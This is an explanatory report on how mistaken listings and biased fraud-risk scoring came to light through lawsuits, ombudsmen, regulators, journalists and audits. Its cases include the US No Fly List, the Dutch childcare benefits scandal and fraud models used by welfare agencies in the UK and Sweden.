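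The ruling led to the exception that lets US persons on the No Fly List ask the government to confirm that they are listed and give reasons. Judge Rushing (2025) describes this procedure, which dates from 2015, in *Long v. Bondi*. The letter of reasons gives the criterion the person met and, where security allows, an unclassified summary of the evidence. The person may reply, and the head of the TSA then decides whether they stay on the list. The Ninth Circuit upheld this procedure in 2019.

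The reasons the government gives can still be too vague to answer. Fahmi Moharam, a citizen of both the United States and Yemen, learned that he was on the list because of "activities" in Yemen. He objected that he could not respond without knowing which activities the government meant (D.C. Circuit, 2025). He submitted a sworn statement that he had gone there to see his family and study religion. The TSA refused to show the classified evidence even to a lawyer with security clearance.

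Challenges to No Fly decisions now go straight to an appeals court, while challenges to the wider watchlist start in a district court. In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) declined to set aside the No Fly listing of a man named Khalid. In a separate appeal over his place on the wider watchlist, the court noted that winning that case would automatically remove him from the No Fly List, and that only an appeals court may order such a removal. Plaintiffs like Khalid may therefore have to pursue two cases over what is essentially one accusation.

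### Removal during a lawsuit

The government can also remove a plaintiff from the list before a judge rules. It can then argue that the case is moot, meaning the court no longer has a dispute to decide.

The government tried this with Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Portland. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) recounts his allegations, which no court has yet tested. He alleges that while he was visiting Sudan, FBI agents told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to help get him off it if he became an informant on his mosque. He says he refused, and that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request.

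Fikre sued in 2013. According to The Washington Times (2024), the Department of Homeland Security reviewed his listing in 2015 and kept him on the list. A year later, while the lawsuit was under way, the government removed him without explaining what had changed. An official later declared that he would not go back on the list "based on the currently available information."

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough to end the case. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct after being sued must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. Otherwise, the defendant could resume it once the case was dismissed (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward*). The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but the government could still relist him for doing similar things in the future. The ruling was provisional and did not decide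 whether the original listing was wrong.

The FBI's lawyer had told the justices that firmer promises were difficult because old information can look different over time, according to another report in The Washington Times (2024). The government also warned that letting such cases continue could force it to disclose classified information, according to The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why the government could not show the evidence to the judge in a secure room, and perhaps to lawyers with clearance. The Court did not require this, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he did not read the decision as requiring the government to disclose classified information.

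Ending these cases early can hide errors. Suppose ten people sue and six of their listings are wrong. If the government removes those six and the courts dismiss their cases, judges rule only on the four correct listings, and the published decisions cover no mistaken listings. Removal helps the plaintiff, but nobody has to explain how the mistake happened or whether it affected other people.

*Fikre* has not stopped courts from dismissing cases after the government takes the plaintiff off the No Fly List. In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit dismissed Moharam's case because the government had removed him and said it would not put him back, as Bloomberg Law's *No Fly List Removal of Yemeni American Moots D.C. Circuit Appeal* (2025) reports. The court therefore did not decide whether the TSA should have given him better reasons.

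In April 2019, the TSA confirmed the No Fly listing of Saadiq Long, a US Air Force veteran. The screening center later removed him from the list while his lawsuit was under way. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia, declared his No Fly claims moot in 2022 but revived them in August 2025 because of *Fikre*. Either the TSA's review had missed an error or something changed afterwards, and a court can find out which only if the case continues.

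### Standing and the 6,332 people who could not sue for damages

Long also wanted to challenge his place on the wider watchlist. To do so, he needed standing, which requires showing that the defendant caused him a concrete injury that a court can remedy. A district judge had dismissed this part of his case. The police department that kept stopping him had agreed not to stop him based on the watchlist alone, and his bank account had been closed while he was on the No Fly List. The Fourth Circuit had also ruled in an earlier case that sharing someone's watchlist status within the government was not an injury. Long had standing in 2025 because the TSA refused him credentials he wanted for his work as a truck driver. Its preliminary refusal letters had arrived shortly before the hearing on his appeal.

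In *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to people who had been matched to a government list, most of whom had no occasion to notice the match. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, offered businesses a product that checked customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Severson notes that the product compared only first and last names, so anyone who shared a name with a person on the list could be flagged as a "potential match." Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a salesman refused to sell him a car.

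He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with these alerts in their files. According to JD Supra, TransUnion had sent reports containing the alert to outside businesses for 1,853 of them, but not for the other 6,332. In 2021 the Court ruled five to four that those 6,332 people, 77 percent of the class, could not sue for damages over the inaccurate files because they had suffered no concrete harm.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. This is a reasonable argument against paying damages to people who had lost nothing. But the best time to correct a false match is before a lender sees it, and the ruling makes it harder to do that through a lawsuit. The plaintiffs had also complained about the format of the letters TransUnion sent them. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages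 Actions* (2021) explains that the rules for these disclosures exist so that people can find and correct errors before anyone else sees them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) notes that the Court did not treat receiving a badly formatted letter as a concrete injury either.

### One case at a time

Ibrahim's lawyers found the cause of her listing by questioning the agent who had nominated her. The government's redress staff were unlikely to find it, because they reviewed existing records and did no fieldwork. But she could sue only because an airline had turned her away and the police had arrested her. Someone who occasionally gets extra screening has much less reason to suspect a listing, and is less likely to persuade a lawyer to spend years on the case.

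People with strong cases are probably more likely to sue, so, as with insurance appeals, the success rate of lawsuits is not an error rate for the whole list. Lawsuits are also slow. According to Papers, Please!, Ibrahim's was still the only No Fly case that had gone to trial by December 2020. By contrast, the screening center had once reviewed the whole No Fly List in about six months.

A class action can reveal more about the scale of a problem than an individual lawsuit can. Ramirez's lawsuit established how many people in the class had alerts in their files. An auditor could compare birth dates in a random sample of such a group to estimate how many of the matches were false. In Ibrahim's case, Alsup ordered the government to disclose her watchlist history, which could not show how many other agents had misread the form.

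## The Dutch tax authority's hidden fraud lists and the National Ombudsman

A lawsuit like Ibrahim's depends on lawyers willing to work for years. A complaint to an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates public bodies, costs nothing, and the ombudsman can request an agency's files without asking a judge. In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly when it stopped their childcare benefit. Their cases were a small part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or reclaimed large sums over minor errors. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

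The tax authority used two separate hidden systems. A statistical model chose childcare benefit claims for manual checks, and staff stored tips and suspicions about taxpayers and benefit claimants in a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signaling facility"). The 232 families came to officials' attention in a third way, when a team of fraud investigators followed up tips about the agency that arranged their childcare.

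### The model that scored childcare claims

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and checks later, so families found not to qualify have to pay it back. In 2013 the department began using a risk-classification model to catch wrong claims before they led to large repayments. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020.

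The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. It scored each new or changed claim from 0 to 1 for risk, using several dozen indicators such as the distance between the home and the childcare location. Each month, staff manually checked the 100 claims with the highest scores. According to another of the department's accounts, they in principle checked every claim above 0.8 and then some of the next highest. During a check, the department could delay payment and usually asked the parent for documents. Neither parents nor the employee handling the claim could see which indicators had raised the score.

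One indicator was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. Non-Dutch claimants got a higher score, though citizenship alone was never enough to put a claim near the top. The model counted people with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found records of the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013. The department removed it after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

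Nationality has some legitimate relevance to the benefit, because foreigners qualify only if they live lawfully in the Netherlands. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, and the data protection authority concluded that using citizenship instead was unnecessary and discriminatory.

At 100 claims a month, staff would have checked about 1,200 a year. The data protection authority established how long the department used the indicator, but not how many people it affected. An auditor with the old scores could estimate the number by recalculating the scores without the citizenship points and counting how many claims drop out of each month's top 100.

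### The register of suspected fraud

FSV was a database that staff searched by hand. It ran from November 2013 to February 2020. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021) counted 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people. The government later put the number of people at about 270,000. At least 1,782 of the people listed were children when staff registered them. Some entries dated from 2000, because staff had copied them from an older system.

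Staff entered anonymous tips, reports from the police and municipalities, and other agencies' requests for information. They also uploaded large batches of tax returns and benefit claims that automated rules had flagged as suspicious. About 87 percent of the entries concerned taxes and 10 percent benefits. Some entries recorded a person's nationality, medical details or criminal history.

In many entries, staff labeled people as fraudsters without proof. When they uploaded suspicious tax returns in bulk, they ticked a box marked "fraud" for all of them. One employee explained that about 80 percent of these returns needed correcting, and conceded that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud. By that estimate, about one in five people in these batches had filed a return that needed no correction. In the largest part of the database, staff had ticked the box for 46.9 percent of 386,475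 entries, or about 181,000.

The tax departments generally did not record the outcome of an investigation in FSV, so a suspicion stayed in the system after they had cleared the person. An employee said that nine times out of ten, staff did not believe tips such as a neighbor owning a big car, but they registered them anyway. The benefits department did record outcomes, although it sometimes ticked the fraud box before finishing its investigation.

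An entry in FSV could lead to closer checks on someone's tax returns and benefits. In some cases the tax authority automatically refused people in debt a payment plan because they were in FSV. In 2013 it also used FSV to supply the risk model's initial data. If the authority treated unproven suspicions as examples of wrong claims, the model learned partly to find people who resembled those officials already suspected.

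It is hard to tell how much harm the register caused. According to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2021), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, 105,000 of the 270,000 people had to repay some benefit for the same tax year in which staff registered them. That is 39 percent, compared with 31 percent of all benefit claimants for 2012 and 20 percent for 2018. But a corrected tax return can lead to a repayment, and suspicious returns were a major source of entries. A fairer comparison would use unregistered people with similar corrections. The authority also kept no log of who looked up which person, so investigators could not trace the effects of an entry that way.

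Most people did not know they were in FSV, even when the tax authority questioned them because of it. In January 2021 the government promised to inform everyone on the list. In the standard letter, *Uw gegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, the tax authority (Belastingdienst) apologized and explained that too many employees had had access to the data, that it had kept the data too long, and that some of the data should never have been there. The data protection authority had to urge the ministry to mention that recipients could ask to see their data.

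The tax authority's own staff found many of these faults before any outsider did. An internal privacy scan in April 2018 identified problems with security, storage periods and the purpose of the data. A fuller assessment in November 2019 recommended replacing FSV. The authority switched FSV off on February 27, 2020, after journalists started asking about it. The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL published the assessment within two days.

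On the day of the shutdown, staff also deleted 52 percent of the entries because they were more than about six years old. The data protection authority could still analyze them because it obtained a backup from before the deletion. In 2022 the authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over FSV. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* attributes €750,000 of the fine to incorrect and outdated information.

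### What the Ombudsman found in 2017

In February 2016 a lawyer complained to the Ombudsman that the benefits department was taking too long to answer seven objections from three of her clients. She added that the department had stopped the benefit of every parent who used the same childminding agency. Van Zutphen could have examined only the delay, but he decided to investigate how the department had treated the whole group.

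His investigators, van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, traced the case back to tips from 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 20 of the agency's childminders, found missing or inconsistent timesheets at many of them, and advised the department to ask each parent for evidence. On July 9, 2014, before it had asked any parent for anything, the department decided to end the benefit of all 232 families from September 1. It then sent them five letters:

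| Date in 2014 | Letter |
|---|---|
| July 15 | You will receive no more childcare benefit (no mention of the right to object) |
| July 21 | Please hand in evidence |
| August 21 | Formal decision: you qualify only for January to August |
| October 20 | You do not qualify for any of 2014 |
| November 21 | Formal decision confirming this |

The law required the department to ask for documents first, then send a reminder, then suspend payment if it had a concrete reason for suspicion, and end the benefit only after establishing that the family did not qualify. Instead, the department started by ending the benefit, and skipped the reminder and the suspension. It told the Ombudsman that it had wanted to prevent parents from fabricating evidence.

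The letters did not list the missing documents. Many parents were on vacation when the request arrived, and according to their lawyer most returned after the deadline. A clerk noted that one couple's papers looked correct and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing, but the department gave none of the parents a second chance to add documents.

To qualify, parents had to have paid all their childcare costs, which many could not do without the benefit. The department then used the unpaid bills as grounds to reclaim what it had paid for January to August. Like a non-response rule, this treated a consequence of the accusation as evidence for it. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, ruled against the department in one family's case in March 2017.

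The parents knew something was wrong and filed 390 objections. The complaint process failed at the review stage, where the department answered 41 percent of the objections late, by an average of 18 months.

Van Zutphen could establish all this without knowing how the risk model worked or which of the 232 families had made mistakes. A Dutch ombudsman assesses whether a public body behaved properly, and he could judge that from the letters, the law and the department's explanations. The families had also all lost a payment they expected, and the lawyer could compare their cases. Claimants whom the model selected had little to compare, since they saw only a request for documents or a late payment.

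But the Ombudsman's office did not discover the role of citizenship. In written answers to the Ombudsman, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes, the department mentioned the risk model and stated that a second nationality or migration background was not a reason for selecting anyone. This was accurate about second nationalities, but it did not cover people without Dutch citizenship, whose scores the model raised. A reader could easily have concluded that nationality played no part.

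### Why his recommendations were not enough

Van Zutphen recommended that the department follow the legal procedure in future, apologize to the families and offer them some compensation. Dutch law allows the Ombudsman to start an investigation on his own initiative and requires officials to answer his questions and hand over documents. But he cannot annul a decision or order an agency to pay anyone, and an agency that rejects his advice only has to tell him why.

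The department promised to change its procedures and review rejected cases from 2014, but it left apologies and compensation unresolved. In September 2017 officials gave the responsible minister a note on the legal consequences of apologizing (Ministerie van Financiën, *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers*, 2017). That month the government told the Tweede Kamer that its approach had caused individual parents "hinder", or inconvenience. In April 2018 Van Zutphen was still asking about the apologies and the number of objections (Ministerie van Financiën, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, 2018). After another Council of State ruling, he again asked the government to find a solution for the families, according to the tax news site Nextens.

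A binding decision would have helped these families sooner, but it would not have found the other victims, because the investigation covered only one childminding agency. Van Zutphen had seen signs of a wider problem. A year earlier he had criticized the same department for making 3,745 families wait three to six months for a different child benefit, and he called the similarity worrying. He could have used his own-initiative power to request a list of every group whose childcare benefit the fraud team had stopped, then examined a random sample of the files to see whether the 232 families were an exception.

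Even then, reviewers would have had to decide what counted as an error. Until October 2019 the courts allowed the department to reclaim a full year's benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their costs. A reviewer who applied the law as the courts then read it would have marked many of these harsh decisions as correct.

### From an internal memo to a parliamentary inquiry

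In March 2017, before the Ombudsman had reached a conclusion, Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the department, wrote a memo arguing that the department had acted wrongly toward the agency's parents and should compensate them. Her conclusion was stronger than the Ombudsman's. She had access to the department's files and understood the Council of State's ruling, but she could not make her superiors act. The memo did not become public until October 2020. Publishing it earlier would have exposed the injustice to these parents but not the risk model, because the memo covered only their treatment.

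Journalists and members of parliament could make the case public, but they depended on leaks, documents from parents and the government's answers. Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported on it for years, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept questioning ministers. An important clue about nationality came from a childminding agency, which, according to Nextens, discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was recording parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A daycare center in Almere raised the alarm when half its parents, almost all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit.

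The data protection authority received a tip about the spreadsheets in April 2017 and asked the tax authority about them that July. The tax authority replied that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch claimants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that this reply was incorrect or incomplete. Investigators then visited the department's offices, inspected its computer systems, questioned staff and demanded the model's scorecards, which listed the points for each indicator.

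Nationality also played a part in fraud investigations outside the model. In January 2014, after a tip about 120 to 150 people with false deductions on their tax returns, the department retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. It found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In another case, it retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian claimants after two identification numbers from an old fraud case became active again, and decided to summon 246 of them.

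Even with this access, the data protection authority could not reconstruct everything. An employee had deleted the results of searches that counted claims by nationality, citing privacy rules. In June 2020, weeks before the report came out, the tax authority disclosed another search that included nationality. The investigators left this search out of the report to avoid delaying it. They also did not examine other benefits or the rest of the tax authority, where the government had found more selection rules that used nationality.

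The parliamentary inquiry of November 2020 could question ministers and officials under oath. Its December report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and also blamed parliament and the courts. The committee focused on who had known what and why nobody had intervened. It left the government's wider fraud policy to a later inquiry, which reported in 2024.

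### Bias in checks on student grants

Students also could not see how another Dutch agency, DUO, chose them for fraud checks. DUO pays student grants and gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to decide whom to check, sometimes with a home visit. The profile used simple rules that gave students points for their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. It did not use nationality or origin. Students knew when DUO accused them of cheating, but they could not see whether it checked other groups as often.

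In June 2023 the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and the Higher Education Press Agency compared cases from 32 lawyers. In 367 of 376 cases (about 98 percent), the accused student had a migration background. This was strong evidence of a problem but did not show how large the bias was, because students who accept an accusation or cannot afford a lawyer do not appear in lawyers' files. Some of the lawyers may also have represented mostly clients with a migration background. DUO stopped using the profile. In March 2024, after a review by the consultancy PwC, the education minister apologized for indirect discrimination.

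Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, then studied the profile using data on more than 250,000 students. DUO did not record students' origins, so Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on origin for groups of students without identifying anyone. Students with a non-European migration background received high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin. The profile could produce this result without data on origin because it gave more points to students who attended vocational college or lived near their parents, which is more common in some groups than in others.

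The researchers could calculate scores for students whom DUO had never checked, so the comparison did not require a random sample of home visits. But it measured only who got a high score. To find out how well the profile detected cheating, or whether one group cheated more than another, DUO would also have to check a random control group.

In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. They did not have to prove their innocence, because the government considered how DUO had selected them unlawful.

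Compensation for the childcare scandal has taken much longer. About 69,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report equal less than 1 percent of the recognized victims. Many parents have also claimed compensation for further losses, such as a lost home or job. The government aims to complete these settlements by the end of 2027, so some families were still waiting in 2026, 12 years after the department stopped the 232 families' benefits.

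## Benefit fraud scoring in the United Kingdom and Sweden

Welfare agencies in the United Kingdom and Sweden have used machine learning to choose which claims to check for fraud, and both have also checked some claims at random. The random checks make it possible to compare the people a model flagged with everyone else. In Sweden, a state inspectorate and two news organizations made this comparison. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions makes the comparison internally and publishes only part of the result.

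### How a fraud score works

Like the Dutch childcare model, these models learn from past claims that staff have judged correct or wrong, and score new claims. Claims that score above a threshold go to an employee, who can ask for documents and decides whether to pay. A lower threshold catches more fraud but puts more honest people through the checks.

One UK model, which scores requests for advance payments, learned from historical claims and fraud referrals, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. These referrals are selective labels because staff can refer only the cases they find suspicious. If staff had mostly investigated young single people, the model would learn to flag more of them.

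The labels also contain the investigators' mistakes. When the department evaluates this model, it counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refused the payment, even if the caseworker wrongly refused an honest claimant.

### What a random control group adds

A hypothetical agency has 20,000 claims, half from group A and half from group B. Its model flags 600 claims from A and 300 from B, and investigators confirm 30 percent of the flags in each group. The agency also checks 500 randomly chosen claims from each group and finds 50 wrong in each.

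| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Flags confirmed | 180 | 90 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate in the random check | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated wrong claims among all 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims the model missed | 820 | 910 |
| Share of correct claims the model flagged | 4.7% | 2.3% |

From the hit rates alone, the model looks equally fair to both groups, and we cannot tell whether 30 percent is good. The random checks show that the model does three times better than chance but misses most of the wrong claims. It also flags honest people in group A twice as often as those in group B, although the two groups make the same number of errors.

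If the random check had found 100 wrong claims in group A instead of 50, the extra flags would have matched a real difference between the groups. Honest people in group A would still have faced more than twice the risk of a wrong flag. Deciding whether that is acceptable requires a judgment about fairness that can't be derived from the numbers. Without a control group, nobody would know whether the extra flags matched a real difference.

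### Housing benefit flags

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the department gives every recipient a risk score through its Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative. About two thirds of the claims flagged as high risk proved legitimate, a much higher share than the department's pilot had led it to expect. *Welfare Data Watch*, a page by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, lists a June 2024 Guardian headline that put the number of people mistakenly flagged at 200,000. These figures imply roughly 300,000 flags, of which about 100,000 led to a correction.

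A pilot can overstate later performance if reviewers check only the cases with the highest scores, or if the first round of reviews corrects the easiest errors and leaves fewer to find.

A hit rate of one in three could still be useful, depending on how often random checks would find errors. If they would find errors in 10 percent of claims, the system more than triples the yield of each review, but if they would find them in 30 percent, it adds almost nothing. The department already has much of the data for this comparison because it estimates fraud and error from random samples of claims. According to *Report on Accounts* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the department measured fraud and error in Housing Benefit this way for 2025–26. The published estimates give the share of money wrongly paid rather than the share of claims with errors, so the department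 would have to count those claims in the sampled files.

These samples also reveal errors that fraud scores are not designed to detect. For 2025–26, the estimates based on them were £1.2 billion in underpayments caused by officials and another £3.7 billion that claimants missed out on through their own mistakes. People who receive too little often do not know it, and a system designed to find overpayments will not alert them.

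### The model for Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit (UC) is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. The first payment can take up to six weeks, so new claimants may ask for an advance, which they later repay. Fraudsters exploited these advances after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) began taking requests online. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, cites an official estimate of 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Since May 2022 the department has used a machine-learning model to score requests for fraud risk.

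The department tested the model for bias before launch and found some evidence of bias against older claimants. In February 2024 it carried out a fairness analysis of the model in live use, comparing how often the model referred people from different groups to a caseworker and how those referrals turned out. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant differences in both measures for age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion.

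Before releasing the document, the department blacked out details showing which age groups the model wrongly flagged more often, how it treated different nationalities, and whether disabled people fared better or worse than others. The department nevertheless concluded that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, because a human makes every decision.

A fuller assessment followed in July 2025, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with a reference group:

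| Group | Reference group | Flag rate relative to reference | Hit rate relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its flags for the older group were correct much less often. The department conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

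The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Flags were about equally reliable for both groups, but because the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, they also received wrong flags at least 2.27 times as often. The higher flag rate could reflect a real difference in fraud rates, or a model that searches one group more thoroughly than the other. Groups A and B in the example above also had equal hit rates. Random checks broken down by nationality would help settle the question, but the assessment does not include any.

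Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test this time. It analyzes data from its optional equality questionnaire only when at least 70 percent of a group has answered, and too few of the people flagged as high risk had responded. The rule is sensible because people who answer may differ from those who don't, but it leaves the department with no evidence either way about race, sex or religion. The assessment treats nationality and reported illness as extra information because neither matches a protected characteristic in the law.

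The department sends random low-scoring requests to caseworkers, who see no score and are not told whether the model selected the case. This is good design because they cannot defer to a score they do not see. The department reports that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in its control sample, which combines random low-scoring and high-scoring requests "in equal proportions." A half-and-half mix could not produce a ratio above 2, because half the control sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests. The department presumably weighted the results or sampled the same fraction of each group.

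The ratio also does not show what share of flags were right, which matters most to claimants. If 2 percent of the control sample was fraudulent, about 6 percent of flags were right, but if 20 percent was fraudulent, most were right. The department published neither the fraud rate in the control sample nor the share of flags that were right.

The Department for Work and Pensions argues that without the model it would have to demand evidence from everyone who needs money quickly. Honest people whom the model flagged waited a median of one day for their advance instead of receiving it the same day, though the median does not show how long the slowest cases took. A refused advance does not end the underlying claim. The benefits also look modest, since the department told members of parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests,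 while the department's other controls had prevented much more fraud.

### How the UK information came out

*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests made since 2018 about the department's fraud detection tools. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. It mostly justified its refusals by citing an exemption for information whose release could hamper law enforcement. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, the regulator for such requests. Other people who had asked for the same documents did not receive them.

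The February 2024 analysis became public through a request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity had also given evidence to parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and its *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias after criticism from the committee. Big Brother Watch obtained further internal documents. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the department also found disparities in several pilot models and went to court to keep details about the advances model's data risks secret.

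Outside pressure can also clear a system of suspicion. Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology, spent three years with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People investigating a benefits algorithm they believed was targeting disabled people. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and never saw the scores. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could have explained this at the start. Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing unfair investigations of disabled people.

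Some concerns did begin with complaints. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended during a review. The team responsible compared databases and did not use the advances model. Currie and Spring cite official figures showing that the department had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them, or 4 percent. The low reinstatement rate may mean that most suspensions were justified, or that many people gave up.

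The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the post-Brexit rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by the advances model and closed the inquiry on August 6, 2026 with no further action. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) reports that IMA staff visited the department and saw classified information, which satisfied them that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. They concluded that EU citizens faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

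This finding does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can produce such a gap without using nationality if it relies on facts that differ between nationalities, just as the Dutch student grant profile relied on facts that differed by migration background. The IMA may still be right about EU citizens, because the published ratio combines them with all other non-UK nationals. Readers cannot check this because the IMA gave no figures of its own.

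### Sweden's random sample

Försäkringskassan, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, introduced a machine-learning model in 2013. One version scored applications for temporary parental benefit, which compensates parents who stay home from work to care for a sick child. A high score triggered an investigation.

In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which supervises the agency, compared mistakes found in random checks with those found in cases the model had selected. It concluded that the model did not treat people equally. The agency rejected this conclusion and questioned whether the inspectorate's tests were an accepted way of measuring equal treatment.

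Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet later asked the agency for the data and were refused. They then asked the inspectorate, which handed it over. As Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* explains, the dataset covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017: 1,047 chosen at random and 5,082 chosen by the model. For each person it recorded whether investigators had found a mistake. The journalists used the random group to estimate how common mistakes were among all 977,730 applicants, and published their results in November 2024:

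| Comparison | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of wrong flags among people with no mistakes | Ratio of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No university degree to degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

An audit of hit rates alone would have missed most of this. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background. But flags on people with a foreign background were also correct more often, which on its own might suggest that the model was biased in their favour.

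The result is clearest for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. The sample was large enough to detect the difference in error rates that would have matched women's share of the flags. If about a fifth of all applicants had made mistakes, that difference would have been around eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points. An earlier randomized experiment, *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007), found that men overused the benefit more, with 28 percent of their use unjustified compared with 19 percent for women.

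One reasonable objection to this comparison is that two groups with the same average error rate can still differ among the most suspicious applications, and the model selected only about one in 200 applicants, from that extreme. The random sample would have included only about five such people, too few to test this. The objection fits the higher hit rate for people with a foreign background, but not the result for women, because flags on women were right slightly less often than flags on men. The data also covers only a single year and does not separate honest mistakes from fraud.

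### The agency's reply and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings or method. It replied that a wrong selection is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision and people receive whatever they are entitled to. Amnesty International reports that wrongly flagged people have complained about delays and legal hurdles. Even random checks can change what people do. *Self‐screening Effects of Monitoring* (Häkkinen Skans and Johansson, 2018) found that parents whose applications the agency had checked at random were less likely to apply again soon afterwards. Some may have stopped cheating, and others may have decided that claiming for a day with a sick child was not worth the trouble.

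The agency had also designed its own fairness test. A group failed the first step if its share of the selected cases was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. A group that passed this step needed no further test. Men made up 44 percent of the random sample, so the model could have selected about three and a half times as many women as men and still passed. When the journalists applied the test to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model.

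In June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry, citing the Lighthouse Reports article (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The agency told IMY in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). As in the No Fly List lawsuits, ending the disputed practice also ended the examination of it.

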